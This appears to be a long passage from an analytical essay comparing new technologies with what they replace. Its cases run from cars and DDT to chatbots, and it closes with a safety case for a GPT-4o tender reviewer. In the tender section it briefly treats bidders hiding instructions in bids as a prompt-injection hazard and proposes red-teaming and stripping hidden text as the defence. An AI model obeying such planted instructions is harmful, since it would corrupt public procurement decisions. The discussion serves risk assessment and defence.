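The third row shows that the model's death rate is too high at first, a problem unrelated to new medicine. Bostrom's baseline of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but his model has 2.5% of people dying each year, or about 200 million. The rates differ because he turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk, whereas most people die late in life. The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. Death rates would rise as the people now alive grew older, so 11 years is somewhat too long, but even at 1% a year the wait would be nearly nine years.

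Another commenter complained that Bostrom models the progress of AI safety in great detail but never estimates the chance of a breakthrough in ageing without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because a fair comparison would set superintelligence against the best medicine that people could realistically develop without it. Demsetz's rule about comparing real alternatives also requires this comparison.

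Bostrom gave no estimate in reply, but agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He noted that progress had been slow, that treatments might be too expensive for most of the world, and that civilisation might collapse in the meantime. He had some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up the research, and took this as another reason to pause late rather than early. If people could somehow be made safe from both ageing and global disasters, he thought that even a view that counts only people already alive would favour developing AI much more slowly.

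## What the cases share and where they differ

Bostrom's comparison leaves out better medicine, much as the car's supporters left out the tram. The gaps differ across the eight cases, though, and in the nuclear case it was the critics who left something out. The table compares the cases on the six questions posed at the start.

| Case | Harms compared | Growth in use | Who gets hurt | Baseline | Does the old harm fall? | Can people undo it? |
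|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars for horses | Manure, flies, accidents | American driving grew about 920-fold after 1910 | City residents before; road users now, mostly in poorer countries | Horses, although trams were already replacing them | Yes, almost completely | Slowly, because cities rebuilt their streets |
| DDT for arsenic | Poisoning of people | Into homes, barns and street trees | Farm families before; birds and fish afterwards | Arsenic, later organophosphates | Yes, on farms | Sales can stop at once, but residues last for years |
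| Nuclear power for coal | Accidents and waste, without coal smoke | Negative in Germany, which closed its reactors | People who breathe smoke; people near a failed reactor | An ideal supply, when the real alternative was mostly coal | It rose where reactors closed | Rarely, once a reactor has closed |
| Social media for television and gatekeepers | Passive viewing, editors' control | To more than 5 billion people | Some teenagers, and people who stay off | Television, not life before the apps | Viewing hardly fell; gatekeepers lost power | One person can leave, but at a cost while friends stay |
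| Driverless cars for human drivers | Crashes | Tiny so far | Fewer road users so far, but delayed ambulances could hurt others | Average drivers, not attentive ones or trains | Yes, per mile, for Waymo | Yes, regulators can suspend the cars |
| Chatbots for no therapist or friend | Depression, loneliness | To hundreds of millions of people | Probably a small share of users, some of them in crisis | No help, though some users have a therapist or friends | Depression eases slightly | Mostly, but not for a user who dies |
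| New AI models for older ones | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Older models stay in use | The public | The latest models, which keep getting more dangerous | No | Not once anyone can download the model |
| Superintelligence for ageing and disease | Deaths of people now alive | To everyone at once | Everyone, including future generations | Life without superintelligence, and little progress against ageing | Nobody knows | No |

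In several cases the new harm came from the same property that removed the old one. DDT's persistence saved farmers work but also poisoned eagles. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable can comfort a lonely person, but it can also agree with someone's delusions. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so both improvements and faults reach the whole fleet. Anyone judging a new technology could start by asking what other effects its main advantage will have.

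### False comparisons and incomplete ones

Some of the comparisons were false. People who expected Germany to become safer by closing reactors in 2011 were wrong, because smoke from the coal burned in their place killed more people than the reactors would have. Shirky hoped that the internet would draw people away from passive viewing, but much of the viewing moved to phones. A new AI model often doesn't replace an older one either, since the older one is still available.

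Other comparisons were true but incomplete. Cars cleaned the streets, DDT spared farm families from arsenic, and social media weakened gatekeepers. Chatbots probably ease depression a little for people who have no other help. The comparison for Waymo's cars is the closest to complete, since the failures it leaves out seem small compared with the injuries avoided so far. Nobody yet knows whether the comparison for superintelligence is true.

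The difference affects how people can find the mistake. To expose a false comparison, someone has to measure the harm that was supposed to fall, as economists did with German power stations. Measuring the old harm does not expose an incomplete comparison. City officials in 1900 could have measured all the manure in New York without learning anything about exhaust. Better evidence on the old harm may even make matters worse by giving people more confidence in a comparison that omits the most important harm.

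### What people knew at the time

When DDT went into use in the 1940s, nobody knew that it would thin eggshells, so independent experts could not have warned about it and no cost-benefit analysis could have included it. Monitoring might have caught it. Museums already held older eggs, so a biologist who had measured fresh ones every few years would probably have noticed the change well before Ratcliffe described it in 1967. But monitoring only works when harm builds up slowly enough for people to react, so it would be no use against a superintelligence that killed everyone.

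Leaded petrol needed a different remedy, because experts had already warned that it would poison people slowly. If the industry had monitored the effects itself, it would have had more data but the same reasons to play down the harm. Independent review suits harms that people know about and ignore, provided the reviewers do not depend on the seller and have more time than the committee on leaded petrol had. DDT was a similar case by 1950, when officials knew that it built up in animals. The risk that a power cut would stall driverless cars belongs in the same category.

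People can also know about a harm and decide to accept it. Ruckelshaus did so when he banned DDT despite the danger that its substitutes posed to farmworkers. After the long hearings, further review would have added little. Whoever makes a decision like this should weigh the harms and benefits openly and publish who gains and who loses, so that the losers can object. Ruckelshaus published his reasons, but that alone did not protect the farmworkers.

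The same harm can move from one group to another as knowledge spreads, as the build-up of DDT in animals did between the early 1940s and 1972. Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The scientists who saw DDT spread between two ponds did not take it as a warning. But "nobody knew" is a poor excuse from a company that chose not to look when it could have found out cheaply.

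### Why people overlook a harm that only one option has

Financial interest explains much of this, as it did with leaded petrol. But experiments suggest that people neglect one-sided information even when they have nothing to gain.

Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, ran five experiments in which people compared pairs of imaginary students and predicted the difference in their college grades. Both students had a score on one measure, such as English skills, and each had a score that the other lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for student A and need to achieve success for student B. The researchers then worked out how much weight people gave each score.

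People gave a measure more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did. Warning people about this did not reduce the effect, and neither did giving them the correct answers and rewarding accuracy. Slovic and MacPhillamy thought this happened because comparing two numbers on the same scale takes less mental effort than comparing numbers on different scales. Deaths per mile appeal for the same reason to someone comparing two kinds of car.

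*The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) tested the idea on choices instead of predictions, with about 3,000 people recruited at an airport and a science museum. In one version, laptop A had 16 megabytes of memory and 8 hours of battery life, and laptop B had a speed of 166 megahertz and 3 hours of battery life. Only battery life could be compared directly, and it favoured A.

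Kivetz and Simonson designed three laptops so that each pair shared a different measure. When separate groups chose between two of them, 62% preferred A to B, 64% preferred B to C and 79% preferred C to A. Majorities can form a cycle like this even if each person's preferences are consistent, so the researchers also asked 94 people to make all three choices. Of these, 28% chose in the same cycle, and only one person chose in the reverse cycle. For yogurts and cordless phones the figures were 14% and 12%, and again almost nobody chose in the reverse cycle. Someone who gave each measure a fixed weight could not choose in a cycle.

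People also found reasons to excuse missing information about an option they liked. In written explanations from 115 people, 12% said a missing fact about an option did not matter when that option was ahead on the shared measure, but only 1% said so when the same option was behind. One person wrote about a health club, "Usually driving time is not a problem for me." People who defend a technology because it beats its predecessor may similarly excuse missing evidence about its side effects.

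The effect carried over into later choices. People who had twice compared yogurts on one measure gave it extra weight when they next compared two yogurts with full information. The share choosing a given yogurt differed by 26 percentage points depending on which measure people had seen before, and by 23 points if they did about ten minutes of other tasks in between. The differences were smaller for laptops, and the one after the break could have been chance.

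Zhang and Markman (1998) studied how a new brand can compete with one that people already know. They distinguished *alignable* features, on which both brands have a value (such as the number of calories), from *non-alignable* features, which only one brand has. According to Kivetz and Simonson's summary, newcomers that do better on alignable features have an advantage over newcomers that offer something unique. For technologies, harms that the old and new share are alignable, and new harms are non-alignable. The match is imperfect because Zhang and Markman studied attractive features, and people may react differently to a unique danger.

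*The Role of Expectations in Comparisons* (Ritov, 2000) reports two experiments in which people gave extra weight to features they did not expect. A surprising harm could therefore count for too much. That would fit the nuclear case, where a rare accident held people's attention and the familiar smoke did not.

### From laptops to policy

Kivetz and Simonson provide a good conceptual replication of the 1974 finding, since they tested the same idea with a different task and far more people. They caution that not every set of three options will produce circular choices, because the result depends on the values and on people's tastes.

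The closest they came to politics was a choice between imaginary candidates for Congress. Among 124 people, the candidate who was ahead on the shared measure won a majority in all three pairs. A decision about pesticides is still very different, because regulators have months to think, staff to advise them and opponents who will point out whatever they have missed. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein applied research on judgement to society's risks in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, but nobody can rerun the DDT hearings with a hundred different regulators to see how often they make the same mistake.

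The experiments may help explain why people ignore a known harm, but they have no bearing on harms that nobody has discovered. Participants gave too little weight to a one-sided score that they could see, whereas the public in 1945 could not see thin eggshells.

When people rated the importance of each measure before they saw the laptops, the share choosing B over C fell from 64% to 43%. The results for yogurt were less clear. A government could do something similar by listing the harms it cares about before a company presents its comparison.

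Another idea is to put every harm on a common scale, but the evidence for it is mixed. Slovic and MacPhillamy found that people still favoured the shared measure when the scores had the same average and spread. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024), in *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, studied a different bias in experiments with 954 adults. When people were choosing between two laptops, adding a third that resembled one of them but was plainly worse made people more likely to choose the one it resembled. This happened reliably when speed and memory were in their usual units, but hardly at all when both were ratings out of ten.

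The horse may have made the car look better in a similar way. It was dirtier and slower than a car but, unlike a tram, could go where there were no rails, so the comparison favoured the car more than the tram. This is speculation, because the participants were choosing laptops and washing machines, not forms of transport.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Some harms appear only when many people use the same system, so comparing one use with another cannot reveal them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this could happen in hiring. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking.

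A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two of three candidates are good and one is weak, but the firms do not know which. Each method puts the weak candidate in these places:

| Method | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own judgement | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The algorithm | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The relative order of the two good candidates is random. For a firm hiring alone, the algorithm is clearly better because it cuts the chance of a weak hire from 30% to 10%.

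Now suppose both firms use their own judgement in 100 rounds of hiring. The firm that goes first hires the weak candidate 30 times. In the other 70 rounds, the second firm has a 30% chance of ranking the weak candidate first and a 20% chance of ranking them second, behind the person the first firm has just hired. It therefore hires the weak candidate in half of those rounds, which adds 35 weak hires, for a total of 65.

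If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that goes first makes only 10 weak hires. But the other firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is the weak candidate 60 times, so the total rises to 70.

Neither firm can improve matters by giving up the algorithm. These are a firm's chances of hiring the weak candidate:

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
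| Firm uses its own judgement | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 19% | 35% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each ends up at 35% instead of 32.5%. Two separate judgements contain more information than one shared ranking, even if the shared ranking is better than either judgement alone.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same thing can happen under fairly general conditions. However good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that both will choose, leaving both worse off. The proof requires, among other things, that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver's journey.

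The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' hires were about 4% less valuable than they would have been with human judgement. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking there is no loss, though under others it can be large.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that a single shared algorithm is less of a problem than critics supposed. Human recruiters share mistakes too, such as overrating attractive people, so replacing them loses less independence than the model assumes. Firms can also gain by looking for information that their rivals lack. And a shared algorithm could combine many separate judgements. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose slightly better people than separate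 firms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But somebody would have to pay for those judgements, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

They are more persuaded by the objection that an algorithm everyone uses may keep choosing familiar kinds of candidates and never correct its underestimates of the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports their general view for one kind of hiring market, where it finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

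The model still shows a weakness in the formula for net harm, in which the new harm per use, u, is fixed. With shared algorithms, u depends on how many other people use them. The same is true of TikTok, which harms non-users more as their friends join, and of driverless fleets, whose cars can all stop at once.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Firms could avoid the problem by using AI models from different companies, but only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing test results. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

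Models from the same company shared more errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Progress may therefore be making models' remaining mistakes more alike.

Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to choose them too. A few questions may also have a wrong answer marked as correct. The figures therefore show that the models are not independent, but they don't establish that the models are more alike than human experts are.

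Newer tests suggest the same. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often overruled a correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 hard science questions. Their shared wrong answers were often confident, so agreement between different companies' models is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

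*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. This measure suits someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's errors better than the share of identical wrong answers does, because that share leaves out every question that only one model gets wrong.

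Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of that gap is harmless, since all the firms were filling the same kind of job and good judges should agree about who is unsuitable. The shared errors change who ends up without a job, but Hedden and Raghavan add that the number of people without one stays the same if the number of jobs does.

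### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

The eight cases do not show that arguments from a predecessor's harms usually fail, because people are more likely to remember replacements that went wrong, such as DDT and leaded petrol. Few remember that match makers replaced white phosphorus, which had rotted factory workers' jaws, with a safer compound that caused no comparable scandal.

Suppose companies replace 1,000 harmful products and 50 of the replacements turn out badly. If historians write about 40 of the 50 failures and only 5 of the 950 successes, a reader will find that 89% of the recorded cases failed, although only 5% of all the replacements did. The 88 alleged false alarms were also a selected sample.

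Researchers could estimate how often promised improvements really fail by choosing cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. They might take every insecticide that a government approved in a certain year, record what the makers said about older products, and follow all the new ones for several decades. Schulz and colleagues did part of this by tracking 381 pesticides instead of a few notorious ones, but they measured changes in total toxicity, not the failure rate.

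Even a complete list would be hard to apply to recent technologies, because some harms take years to appear. DDT had been on sale to the public for about 20 years when Ratcliffe described the thin eggshells, and Waymo's driverless service has been open to the public for only six. Crashes show up much faster than damage to wildlife, so Waymo's good record already counts for a lot. A few years without clear evidence of damage count for much less with chatbots and companion apps, where the possible harms include friendships that slowly fade.

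## Writing a safety case that counts new harms

Officials have to approve new systems before their long-term effects are known, so in some industries they ask the developer for a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and companies now write them for aircraft, trains and driverless cars. A safety case can usefully compare a new system with the one it replaces, as long as it also covers harms that the old system never caused.

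### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. Midgley could have filled them in for the refrigerant R-12 like this:

| Part | R-12 in 1930 |
|---|---|
| Objective | A leak should not poison or burn anyone in the house |
| Argument | R-12 is far less toxic than sulphur dioxide and, unlike methyl chloride, does not burn |
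| Evidence | Tests on animals and with flames |
| Scope | Household refrigerators |

The ozone layer falls outside both the objective and the scope.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. Any of the three can involve a comparison with an older system. The claim may be that the new system is at least as safe, the evidence may be both systems' scores on the same test, and the argument is then that equal or better scores make the new system acceptable.

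That argument needs two more premises: that the older system was acceptably safe, and that the test covers every harm that matters. One of Lee and colleagues' illustrations lacks both. It is an argument that a new language model is safe because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. Having millions of users doesn't make those models safe, and a benchmark may miss harms that the older models didn't cause.

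### "At least as good overall"

French railway engineers have a rule for comparisons of this kind, which Global Railway Review calls GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". A 2017 French decree uses almost the same wording. It requires any new metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones for passengers, staff and third parties, allowing for advances in good practice.

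The word "overall" could let a builder offset a new danger with an improvement somewhere else. STRMTG, the French agency that oversees tram and metro safety, restricts this in its official guide, *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). A builder may not offset a higher risk of derailment, which could kill many people at once, by protecting individual pedestrians better. The older system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety flaw. Matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough, and an innovation with no comparable predecessor needs its own risk analysis.

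STRMTG also refuses to count the lives saved when people switch from driving to the new tram. A city deciding whether to build a tram line should count those lives. But almost any tram is safer than driving, so a builder who could count them too would have little reason to make the tram itself safe.

The European Union (2013) applies similar limits to railways in general. An older system can serve as a reference only if it would still qualify for approval today, and only for the hazards it shares with the new system. The builder must show that any other hazard is acceptable, either by following a recognised code of practice or by estimating the risk directly.

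Engineers also use standards that do not depend on a predecessor. One is a limit on absolute risk. Under the European rules, for example, designers have done enough about a technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident if they show that it will happen no more than once in a billion operating hours. Another is the British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which some risks are too high to justify and some are low enough to leave alone. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Britain's safety regulator has suggested 1 in 10,000 as the highest tolerable yearly risk of death for a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further action.

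A system can pass one standard and fail another. Suppose each passenger's yearly risk of death is 4 in 10,000 on an old system and 3 in 10,000 on its replacement. The replacement passes GAMAB but fails the British limit. A redesign that lowered the risk to 0.5 in 10,000 would pass both, but under ALARP the operator would still have to fit a cheap guard that lowered the risk further.

### An AI reviewer for government tenders

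Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government pilot that uses AI to help evaluate tenders, the bids that suppliers submit for public contracts. Normally two officials score each tender separately and settle any differences by discussion or with the help of a third person. The pilot replaced one official with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the tender and the scoring rules in its prompt. The developers chose not to train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with officials only by imitating them.

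Nobody can say what the correct score for a tender is, so the claim in the safety case is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. To test this, human pairs and human-AI pairs scored the same 200 synthetic tenders. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pairs 2.8%. Lee and colleagues, who had also set a threshold of 5%, conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

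The result supports the modest claim that replacing one official with GPT-4o did not greatly increase disagreement on 200 invented tenders. Testing the predecessor the same way as its replacement was good practice, and is missing from many comparisons.

It doesn't show that the AI made the process more consistent. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender out of 200. If each tender counts once, as either consistent or not, chance could move the difference by about 3.3 points in either direction, so the mixed pairs could really disagree twice as often as the human ones. (The true margin may be narrower, since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 tenders, so the rates are presumably averages over several scores for each tender.)

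The 5% threshold is also unclear. Lee and colleagues introduce it as a limit on how much worse the new process may be, but then compare it with the mixed pairs' total inconsistency rate of 2.8%. If the threshold limits the increase, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8%.

A bigger problem is that agreement is a poor measure of safety. The government uses two reviewers so that each can catch the other's mistakes, but a second reviewer who copied the first would always agree and catch none. The reviewers worked independently in the test, whereas in practice the AI gives the official its assessment and reasons. A hurried official may accept them, and inconsistency would then fall even though the reviewers were catching fewer mistakes.

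Lee and colleagues list nine kinds of risk that the comparison should cover, including security, fairness and privacy, but they give a figure only for inconsistency. In their review of 112 studies, they also note that comparative claims often don't establish whether the older system was acceptably safe.

### What 200 clean cases can show

Suppose that a serious failure never occurred in the 200 tenders. For example, the AI never obeyed an instruction that a bidder had hidden in a document. If the true rate of such failures is p and the cases are independent, then:

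chance of seeing no failures in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. They call this the *rule of three*.

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

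The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero, but 200 clean cases cannot rule out a rate of 15,000 failures per million decisions. The real limit could be higher, because synthetic tenders built from one template are not fully independent. The rule also covers only failures the testers were looking for and would have recognised.

### Rebuilding the tender case

A stronger safety case for the same system would take eight steps:

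1. Compare the old and new processes on their shared harms, with a stated margin.
2. Search for hazards by starting from the new system.
3. Set absolute limits for new harms.
4. Multiply the risks by expected use.
5. Report results for each group of people affected.
6. Show that the old harm falls.
7. Compare the system with other alternatives too.
8. Decide in advance what would lead to its withdrawal.

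Before the comparison, the government would choose how much extra inconsistency it could accept and explain why. The 200 tenders are enough to test for an increase of five percentage points. If the government would accept an increase of only one point, then to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the AI met the standard, it would need about 3,600 tenders for each kind of pair, assuming that both kinds really disagree 3% of the time.

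The government could also measure mistakes directly, even though tenders have no correct overall score. The writer of a synthetic tender can leave out a compulsory insurance certificate or put an error in the price. The testers would then know what a good reviewer should find and could count how often each kind of pair missed it.

### Finding hazards in the new system

If the developers start from the faults of human reviewers, they will probably look for tiredness, inconsistency and favouritism. They will find different hazards if they start from how the AI works. A bidder can try to give the AI instructions in the text of a bid. The AI may prefer bids written by a similar model. Its supplier may update it without warning. And if every department uses it, a bidder it underrates could lose contracts across government.

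The European Union requires railway builders to have a team with wide expertise look for all reasonably foreseeable hazards in the whole system, including where it connects to other systems. The builders must record each hazard and reassess the risk if they discover another while checking the safety measures. A tender team could do the same with a procurement lawyer, a security tester and a few professional bid writers.

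The loss of a British military aircraft shows what can happen when people skip this work. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely reached a hot-air pipe. The official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the Nimrod's recently completed safety case had missed this danger. The people responsible widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. They left about 40% of the listed hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

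The Nimrod's safety case had, in effect, used the aircraft's own past as the baseline. But the air force first fitted the Nimrod for mid-air refuelling in 1982, so its earlier flights were no evidence about the danger from refuelling. Developers make a similar assumption when they treat an AI model as safe because previous versions caused no serious trouble.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply safety engineering methods to safety cases for the most capable AI models. They complain that these cases concentrate on the moment of release and base the claim that a model is safe on tests having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because engineers have reduced its dangers throughout its design, though they also test it, for instance by checking what happens when a bird hits it.

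Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards before they build a model, remove the ones they can and reduce the rest. Developers should track each hazard in a log, and a named person should decide whether to accept the risk that remains. Otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutinizing it.

They are right that testing just before release comes too late for some remedies. A developer can keep information about weapons out of the training data, but cannot easily remove it from a finished model. But their sample safety case is only a sketch that covers two hazards and has "X%" where most of the results should be. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of safety engineering, so experience alone does not prevent paper safety. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", which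 would start from what could go wrong, but Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

Other researchers doubt that safety cases suit AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may make people feel safer than they are. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they work.

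### Limits on new harms

Comparing an AI system with what it replaces is little help when a harm is new, because the predecessor's rate is zero. Regulators need an absolute limit, since they would otherwise have to either reject every new technology or accept any amount of the harm. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as an illustration for advanced AI, that the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people should be below 1 in 10 million a year. Anthropic also has a rule that it must report a significant absolute risk even when its marginal risk is small, which keeps a comparison from hiding the total.

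For tenders, the government might decide to accept no more than ten scores a year corrupted by some random fault, such as the AI misreading a table of prices. What that means for testing depends on how often officials use the system:

| Evaluations a year | Highest acceptable rate | Clean test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

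A test nearly large enough for one department is far too small for a whole government. The government should also estimate whether use will grow, since departments may invite more bids once evaluating them is cheap.

Counting clean cases doesn't work for deliberate attacks. A random sample may contain no hidden instructions, but bidders will learn which tricks succeed and repeat them. For this hazard, the government should pay skilled people to attack the system and remove hidden text from each document before the AI reads it.

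### Effects on different groups

An average over all tenders could also hide harm to small firms, first-time bidders or second-language writers. If only 20 of the 200 test tenders came from first-time bidders and none suffered a serious failure, the group's true rate of serious failure could still be nearly 14%. The testers would have to include many more such tenders than a random sample would contain. Koopman and Widen's demand that driverless cars not transfer risk to vulnerable people requires the same kind of check.

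A product can also affect people who never use it, and American tobacco law takes them into account. Since 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product has had to show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA must consider the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco, and weigh how likely current users are to quit and how likely other people are to start.

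E-cigarettes expose people to far fewer toxic chemicals than cigarettes do. A smoker who switches completely benefits, but one who vapes and keeps smoking gains little, and a teenager who vapes but would never have smoked is worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaping does a tenth of the harm of smoking, and that for every smoker who switches, nine people who would otherwise have used neither take up vaping. The benefit to public health then disappears.

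In October 2021 the FDA authorised its first e-cigarette, the tobacco-flavoured Vuse Solo. It judged that the likely benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to young people, provided the company restricted its marketing. The FDA has rejected applications for more than a million flavoured products, mainly because sweet and fruity flavours attract teenagers.

### The old harm and the other alternatives

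The FDA checks whether e-cigarettes displace cigarettes, because they do smokers little good otherwise. A government should likewise check that its AI reviewer reduces the harm it was supposed to reduce. If the aim is to save officials' time, the government should measure the total hours spent on each tender before and after the change, because the hours saved on a second reviewer may go into checking the AI's reasons and answering complaints from losing bidders. If the aim is fairness, it should check whether there are fewer unfair decisions, since reviewers can disagree less without deciding more fairly.

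The FDA also compared sweet and fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes with tobacco-flavoured ones, not just with cigarettes. It expected companies to show that the sweet or fruity flavour helped adult smokers more than the tobacco flavour would. A fruit-flavoured product could be much safer than a cigarette and still fail, because a less tempting product might help smokers just as much.

Keeping two human reviewers is only one alternative to replacing an official with the AI. The government could also write clearer scoring rules or use simple software to check for missing documents. Or it could keep both officials and add the AI as a third reviewer, which would cost more but preserve two independent human judgements. The safety case should explain why replacing an official is better than each of these.

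### Deciding in advance when to stop

After a launch, people who have invested in a system can usually find a reason to keep it running. The developers should therefore write down beforehand what would make them suspend it. For the tender system, the triggers might be:

- the supplier changes the model;
- a hidden instruction affects any score;
- inconsistency stays above 4% for three months;
- inconsistency falls below 1%, which could mean that officials are copying the AI;
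- one group of bidders starts losing more often and nobody can explain why.

A named official should have the power to suspend the system without asking its developers. The government would also need enough trained reviewers to take over, so it should not dismiss them all in the first year. Lee and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of the tender system. In their review, at most a tenth of the studies connected a safety case's claims to monitoring and action after release.

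### Keeping something worse

Requirements like these can do harm by delaying a better system. If a government insisted on 300,000 clean cases before using the AI at all, it might keep a worse process for years.

Tobacco law illustrates the problem. Cigarettes already on the American market in February 2007 never had to pass the public health test that e-cigarettes face, and they would almost certainly fail it. Smokers can therefore buy those cigarettes while a much less dangerous product waits for approval.

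Releasing a system in stages is a partial answer. The AI could first score 3,000 real tenders without affecting any decision, at little risk to bidders. If no serious failure occurred, the government could use it on a limited number of live tenders, then on more. In this example, it limits each stage so that even the highest plausible failure rate would lead to about ten failures:

| Clean cases so far | Highest plausible rate | Size of the next stage |
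|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 13,000 | 0.023% | 43,000 |
| 56,000 | 0.0054% | 187,000 |

After three live stages, the AI would have scored more than 240,000 tenders. The government would have learned most of what it needed to know from useful work instead of from a test that delayed the launch.

This works only if failures come to light quickly and the government can stop in time. It would not have caught DDT's effect on eggshells within a few stages. It also can't protect people from a single failure that kills thousands, or from a model whose weights anyone can download.

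Another partial answer is to examine the old process as strictly as the AI that would replace it. Human reviewers should face the same planted errors, and the government should look for bribery, favouritism and bias against small firms in past decisions. If the old process fails the limits set for the AI, the government has good reason to speed up the trial, or to accept a somewhat higher risk from the AI for a fixed period while it improves both. The old process's failures would still not show that the AI is safe, just as a railway that could not win approval today cannot serve as a reference for a new one.
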